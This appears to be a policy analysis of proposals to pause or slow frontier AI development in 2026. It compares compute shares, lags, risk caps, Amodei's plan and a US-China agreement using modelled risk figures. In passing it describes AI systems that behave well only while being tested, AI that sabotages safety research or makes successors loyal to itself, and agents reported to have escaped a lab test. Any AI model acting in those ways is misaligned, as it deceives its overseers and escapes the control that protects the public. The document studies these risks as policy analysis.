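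In one scenario with AGI five years away, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. By Bostrom's measure, people alive today do better with the tests in both scenarios. But the model doesn't account for systems that can tell when they are being tested, and a dangerous system that behaved well only during tests could end a pause too soon.

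Several signs would suggest that people are about to end a pause too early:

- Researchers are still finding serious new problems in existing models, or are still fixing known ones quickly.
- Safety methods developed on smaller models fail on the most capable existing ones, which makes them unlikely to work on the next.
- Models behave noticeably worse when researchers suppress their awareness of being tested.
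- Developers have stored up enough chips and methods to jump several levels, but researchers have prepared only for the next one.
- The agreed end date has arrived, and nobody has checked whether the shortfall has closed.

Other signs would suggest that a pause has gone on too long:

- Months of research no longer change informed estimates of the risk, and the main open questions require a stronger model.
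- The risk from AI is falling by less than Carlsmith's break-even rate of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year.
- Less careful developers outside the agreement are about to overtake those who paused.
- Officials keep postponing the end date without giving any new evidence or saying what would persuade them to resume.

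## Comparing the proposals for restraint made in 2026

The most detailed plans for restraint within one country come from the AI Futures Project, which set out four options for the US government in August 2026. It recommends adopting them roughly in order of difficulty, starting with a pause, but choosing only one of the second and third.

### Four options for the US government

The first option is a temporary pause. The government would require each company to use its computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any remaining chips idle. Companies would keep earning money, and auditors would have only one thing to check. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap with two weaknesses. Companies might generate training data in advance and save it for later, and their staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

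Companies could also keep buying chips. Under the earlier rough split between chips and methods, the carry-over share q would be at least 0.54. The learning ratio e would fall because safety researchers would have no chips for experiments. Gan puts e at 0.5 for this kind of pause, assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no computing power of its own.

The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would therefore be paying for research that its competitors could use. However, it might keep its best methods out of the published experiments,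 making the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and let auditors approve some secrecy. This option raises e, but companies could move their chips back to capability research on the day the rule ended.

The third option is a lag, under which companies could use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research or make its successor loyal to itself. The public would also get new models before companies used them for research. The lag would slow progress most if AI is speeding up research a great deal, so people who doubt that it is would expect to lose little by agreeing. The lag leaves e unchanged if safety researchers are exempt and lowers it if they are not. The overhang is the newer models, which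 companies could use for AI research as soon as the rule ended.

The fourth option is a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, or using a safer but less efficient design. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if governments can run it well. But companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The cap raises e only if companies respond with more safety research, and the overhang grows for as long as the cap slows them down.

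### How long each rule keeps dangerous models in use

Gan modeled versions of all four options together with a pause in which companies move computing power from capability research to safety research. Each policy delays development by up to 12 months, about the time China would need to catch up. Gan had to lengthen the lag from nine months to 21 to allow the full 12-month delay, because under Gan's equations a nine-month lag would extend the 18-month takeoff period by only about 7.6 months.

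The rules add time at very different levels of capability. Three-quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the upper half of the capability range, and Gan's equations give these results for each rule:

| Rule | Safety learning under the rule (normal = 1) | Jump in research speed if the rule ended | Months in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | – | 2.9 |
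| 12-month pause, all chips serving customers | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.7 |
| 12-month pause devoted to safety | 2.2 | 2 times | 2.1 |
| Minimum shares | 1.6 | 2.5 times | 3.8 |
| 21-month lag | 1 | Nearly 8 times near the end | 7.6 |
| Risk cap | Up to 2.2 once companies reach the cap | More than 15 times near the end | About 13 |

For the pauses, the jump is the change in research speed from just before the pause to just after it. For the other rules, it is the difference in research speed between an unrestricted company and one still following the rule.

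The two pauses shorten the time spent with the most dangerous models, because companies resume with more chips. Minimum shares add about 11 of their 12 months in the lower half of the range, which the AI Futures Project sees as their weakness. The lag and the cap add much more time near the top, where stronger AI could help most with safety research. But each month there is also the most dangerous, and a sudden end to the rule at that point would release the most progress.

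### Why some rules can raise the risk

Gan tested the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The full-speed risk was 75 percent in every case, and Gan readjusted each rule to use the same 12 months. The table shows how many percentage points each rule took off the risk. A minus sign means the rule raised the risk.

| Version of safety research | Minimum shares | Pause devoted to safety | Pause, all chips serving customers | Risk cap | Lag |
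|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 60.1 | 20.3 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of early knowledge becomes useless | 47.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
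| Research speeds up as computing power grows | 70.9 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | 12.3 | −23.9 | 6.8 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | 60.3 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| The final model stays dangerous after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 11.8 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

Minimum shares lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause devoted to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The cap's effect ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by about 24, and the lag's effect ranges from lowering it by 36 points to raising it by 12.

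The cap and the lag can either lower or raise total risk because they make companies spend so long with very capable models. The extra time lowers the total only if researchers learn enough to make up for the added exposure. They do if research becomes more productive as AI improves or computing power grows, or if danger continues after the takeoff period, since late discoveries then keep protecting people. If research is weak, a cap lowers the hazard in each month but adds so many months that the total rises.

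The cap does poorly partly because of how Gan's company complies with it. The company follows its normal path until it reaches the cap, then slows down and moves the spare computing power to safety research. By then it already has dangerous models. A company that expected the cap could do this research earlier, and the AI Futures Project hopes that a cap would give companies a reason to plan ahead. A government that adopted a cap should therefore not assume that companies will comply in the safest way.

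Safety research has some effect in all ten versions. If it has none, minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points and the lag raises it by 17. So even minimum shares are safe only if research has some effect, though a quarter of the standard productivity is more than enough.

Gan also tested a rule that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, which leaves capability research alone and delays nothing. The rule lowers the risk by 7 to 44 points across the ten versions. That is less than minimum shares do, but it does not reduce the lead over China. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot that could work much like this, with 5 to 20 percent of computing power reserved for safety research.

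### Promising both a risk cap and a deadline

A cap sets how much danger people accept, so development is delayed further if safety research is less productive than expected. With minimum shares, the date stays fixed and the level of danger depends on how the research goes. If research were half as productive as Gan's standard assumption, the original cap would delay development by 25 months instead of 12, and at a quarter of the standard the delay would be 52 months. Such delays would give China ample time to catch up.

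A government might therefore want to promise both a cap on risk and a delay of no more than a year. No policy can meet both limits if researchers' productivity is less than 0.57 times the standard assumption. Gan's learn-first policy, which starts with a year of only safety research, meets both if productivity is at least 0.69 times that assumption.

At a productivity of 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 units of safety knowledge on Gan's logarithmic scale, and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total, 4.74, is exactly what the last and most dangerous step requires. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy can keep both promises.

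With better evidence about research productivity, customers would lose much less when the promises were kept. If a government could be sure that research was at least as productive as the standard assumption, the company could start with 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services, compared with 13 percent at a productivity of 0.69. But if half of early knowledge became useless as models improved, the learn-first policy would need a productivity of 1.07, above the standard. The standard rests on the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures and on Gan's choice to treat the project's regime of risk limits as a 12-month pause, so a government that made both promises today would also be guessing.

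### What a rival changes

US companies lead Chinese ones by only four to eight months, according to the AI Futures Project, which is less than the year that China would need to catch up with a halted US. The two figures are compatible because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's speed as:

follower's speed = a + δG

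Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops, copying slows as the gap shrinks. With constant a, the follower catches up after:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower would take 12 months to catch up, copying would at first account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Stronger security could therefore delay the follower. In Gan's full scenario, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15.

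A rival also changes which domestic rules look good. Gan assumes that the follower races ahead and that its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and devotes the pause to safety, and to 41 percent under minimum shares with 5 percent for capability research. The lag raises it to 87 percent and the cap to 97 percent, even though both make the leader's own AI safer, because they slow the leader near the end of takeoff, when the follower draws close and runs comparably dangerous models with fewer safeguards.

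These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when one completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent with the leader's pause and 86 percent with minimum shares. In that case, a country acting alone can do little to reduce the risk, however well it designs its rules.

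### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

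Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. He said AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI's test in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The plan keeps e high because companies would keep training models and researchers would keep studying them. Its effect on q depends on the limits to progress, which companies and governments would still have to settle. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". The AI Futures Project thinks the US can gain at most about a year if China does not slow down, so the second year would probably depend on the third and hardest step.

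*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also delaying its own training. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

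This waiting period is a short version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. By Gan's equations, a 14-day wait would lengthen the takeoff period by about three weeks, and a 90-day wait by about three and a half months. Much of the added time would come late in takeoff, as it does with the nine-month lag. Anthropic's wait is therefore useful mainly as practice and as a precedent, unless companies use the two weeks for tests that a model must pass before they use it at all.

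Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. Embedded evaluators only partly address Karpf's objection, because a company that invites them voluntarily can also stop inviting them, and legislation would address it better. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that bills have largely stalled in Congress, but that Democrats may pass one after they take control of both chambers in January, even if the White House is unreceptive.

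### Plan A and the agreement clock

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited facilities, and researchers publish their work.

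A shared pause avoids the main danger of pausing alone. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 27 percent with a joint pause of 12 months, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36 months, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. But each country might gain by secretly continuing development, so the agreement lasts only if both expect to detect cheating in time to respond.

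Gan works out when that holds by giving each country an illustrative payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and the other fails to respond. If the other side catches the cheat in time, both go back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of catching it is high enough:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

This requires a p of about 32 percent. If inspectors would find a breakout at a rate of m a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), so mw has to be at least 0.383. More monitoring raises m but lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, its gain from pausing together instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The other country therefore needs at least about 6.9 months to respond.

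The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because chips keep accumulating and a secret project that starts later can move faster. In the example, China's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would no longer accept the burden of enough monitoring.

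Several changes move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| China does as much safety research as the US, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The US needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
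| The countries start equal, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Gan chose the payoffs and costs, so the exact number of months means little. The example also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss. In Gan's simulation, the US still reaches the end of the takeoff period first after it restarts, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a breakout.

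Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Extending Gan's equations that far gives a catch-up time of only about five weeks near the end. Monitoring would have to be more than six times cheaper than in Gan's example, or about five times cheaper with matched safety research. A country that needed more than five weeks to restart would have no time to respond. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Gan's example freezes AI at an earlier stage than Plan A does, but they show the kind of terms a five-year pause needs. The simplest is a limit on new chips, since the catch-up time stops shrinking if computing power stops growing. Without that limit, the parties would have to keep improving their inspections or agree to an earlier restart.

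The AI Futures Project warns that idle chips could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed, so it proposes a mechanism it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". It also wants governments to develop hardware that can verify how chips are used, and to keep hidden data centres from multiplying before any deal. Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause, which would give governments time to prepare. Without that preparation, the two countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to convince each other that they had paused.

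### A long halt or none at all

Some people think all these proposals are far too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, argued in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He expected that making superintelligence safe could take at least 30 years, half as long as it had taken to develop the AI of the time, and that people could not learn from a failed first attempt because they would not survive it. On this view, the safety requirement is far above what researchers know, and a year or two of delay barely changes the outcome. Wei Dai's example of four separate problems supports part of this argument, because the early years of a pause achieve little if people have to solve all four.

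A halt of 30 years would have to cover chips as well as training. If computing power kept growing, after even five years there would be almost no time to respond to a violation. Better methods would also gradually let smaller projects build dangerous AI. A halt that long would leave people exposed to other risks for decades. Those who favour it accept these drawbacks because they consider the alternative worse, and if they are right about the safety requirement, the calculation favours a halt.

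Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Others reject even a slowdown, arguing that the method for building powerful AI is so simple, and its military and economic value so large, that rival states would carry on and nobody could stop them. Nora Belrose also argues against a pause, because it would deprive safety researchers of new models.

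The argument about rivals is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short one, because the US could stop for some months and still be ahead. The benefits of AI are also a stronger reason against long pauses than short ones, since losing a month of them matters little compared with lowering the risk by several percentage points. Amodei's third reason does not settle the question, because people who believe that safe AI is possible can still disagree about how long it will take to learn to build it.

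Advocates of a long halt and opponents of any pause often agree that safety research would achieve little during a year without new models. They disagree about what to do because the advocates would wait for something other than ordinary research, such as people with enhanced intelligence, while the opponents expect the answers to come from building better AI. Evidence that researchers could learn a lot from existing models in a year would weaken both positions.

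### Choosing without knowing the curve

A government cannot wait for these disputes to end, but it can give each requirement curve a probability and compare plans. In the running example, the total delay needed by level 20 is 2 years under the fixed curve, 4 under the linear curve and 18 under the convex one. Suppose that someone gives the first two curves a probability of 40 percent each and the third 20 percent:

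| Plan | Chance of meeting the requirement at level 20 | Average unnecessary delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for 2 years | 40% | None |
| Pause for 4 years | 80% | 0.8 years |
| Pause for 18 years | 100% | 12 years |
| Pause for 3 years, then extend if necessary | Up to 100% | 0.4 years |

The last plan is best if people can find out which curve applies, and the third year of the pause makes this possible. After a two-year pause, developers would reach level 11 when researchers had 75 units of safety knowledge, which is enough under the fixed curve but not under the linear curve (77 units) or the convex one (84.7). After a three-year pause, researchers would have 85 units, which is enough under all three. Developers could then build level 11 safely, and researchers could use it to measure how much the requirement had risen.

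The plan also depends on the government's ability to extend the restraint when necessary. If elections, lobbying or a rival's progress prevented half of the necessary extensions, the chance of success would be only 70 percent, and a fixed four-year pause would be better. The extendable plan is better only if the government has more than a two-in-three chance of extending the restraint when necessary.

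Someone with little confidence in any set of probabilities can start with measures that help on every plausible assumption. In Gan's ten versions, these are minimum shares, either kind of pause, and computing power reserved for safety research. The pause devoted to safety cuts the risk several times as much as the AI Futures Project's pause, in which all chips serve customers, so it is worth finding a way to verify that companies are doing safety research. Publishing the results, as the project suggests for its minimum shares, might also work for a pause. A lag or a strict risk cap relies on safety research being productive or becoming so, and a government could add one later if the evidence supports it.

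Another advantage of minimum shares is that a government can tighten or loosen them as it learns more by changing a percentage. To keep that power when it matters, a law could leave the restrictions in place until regulators publish evidence for relaxing them, and require regulators to review the evidence on set dates at regular intervals.
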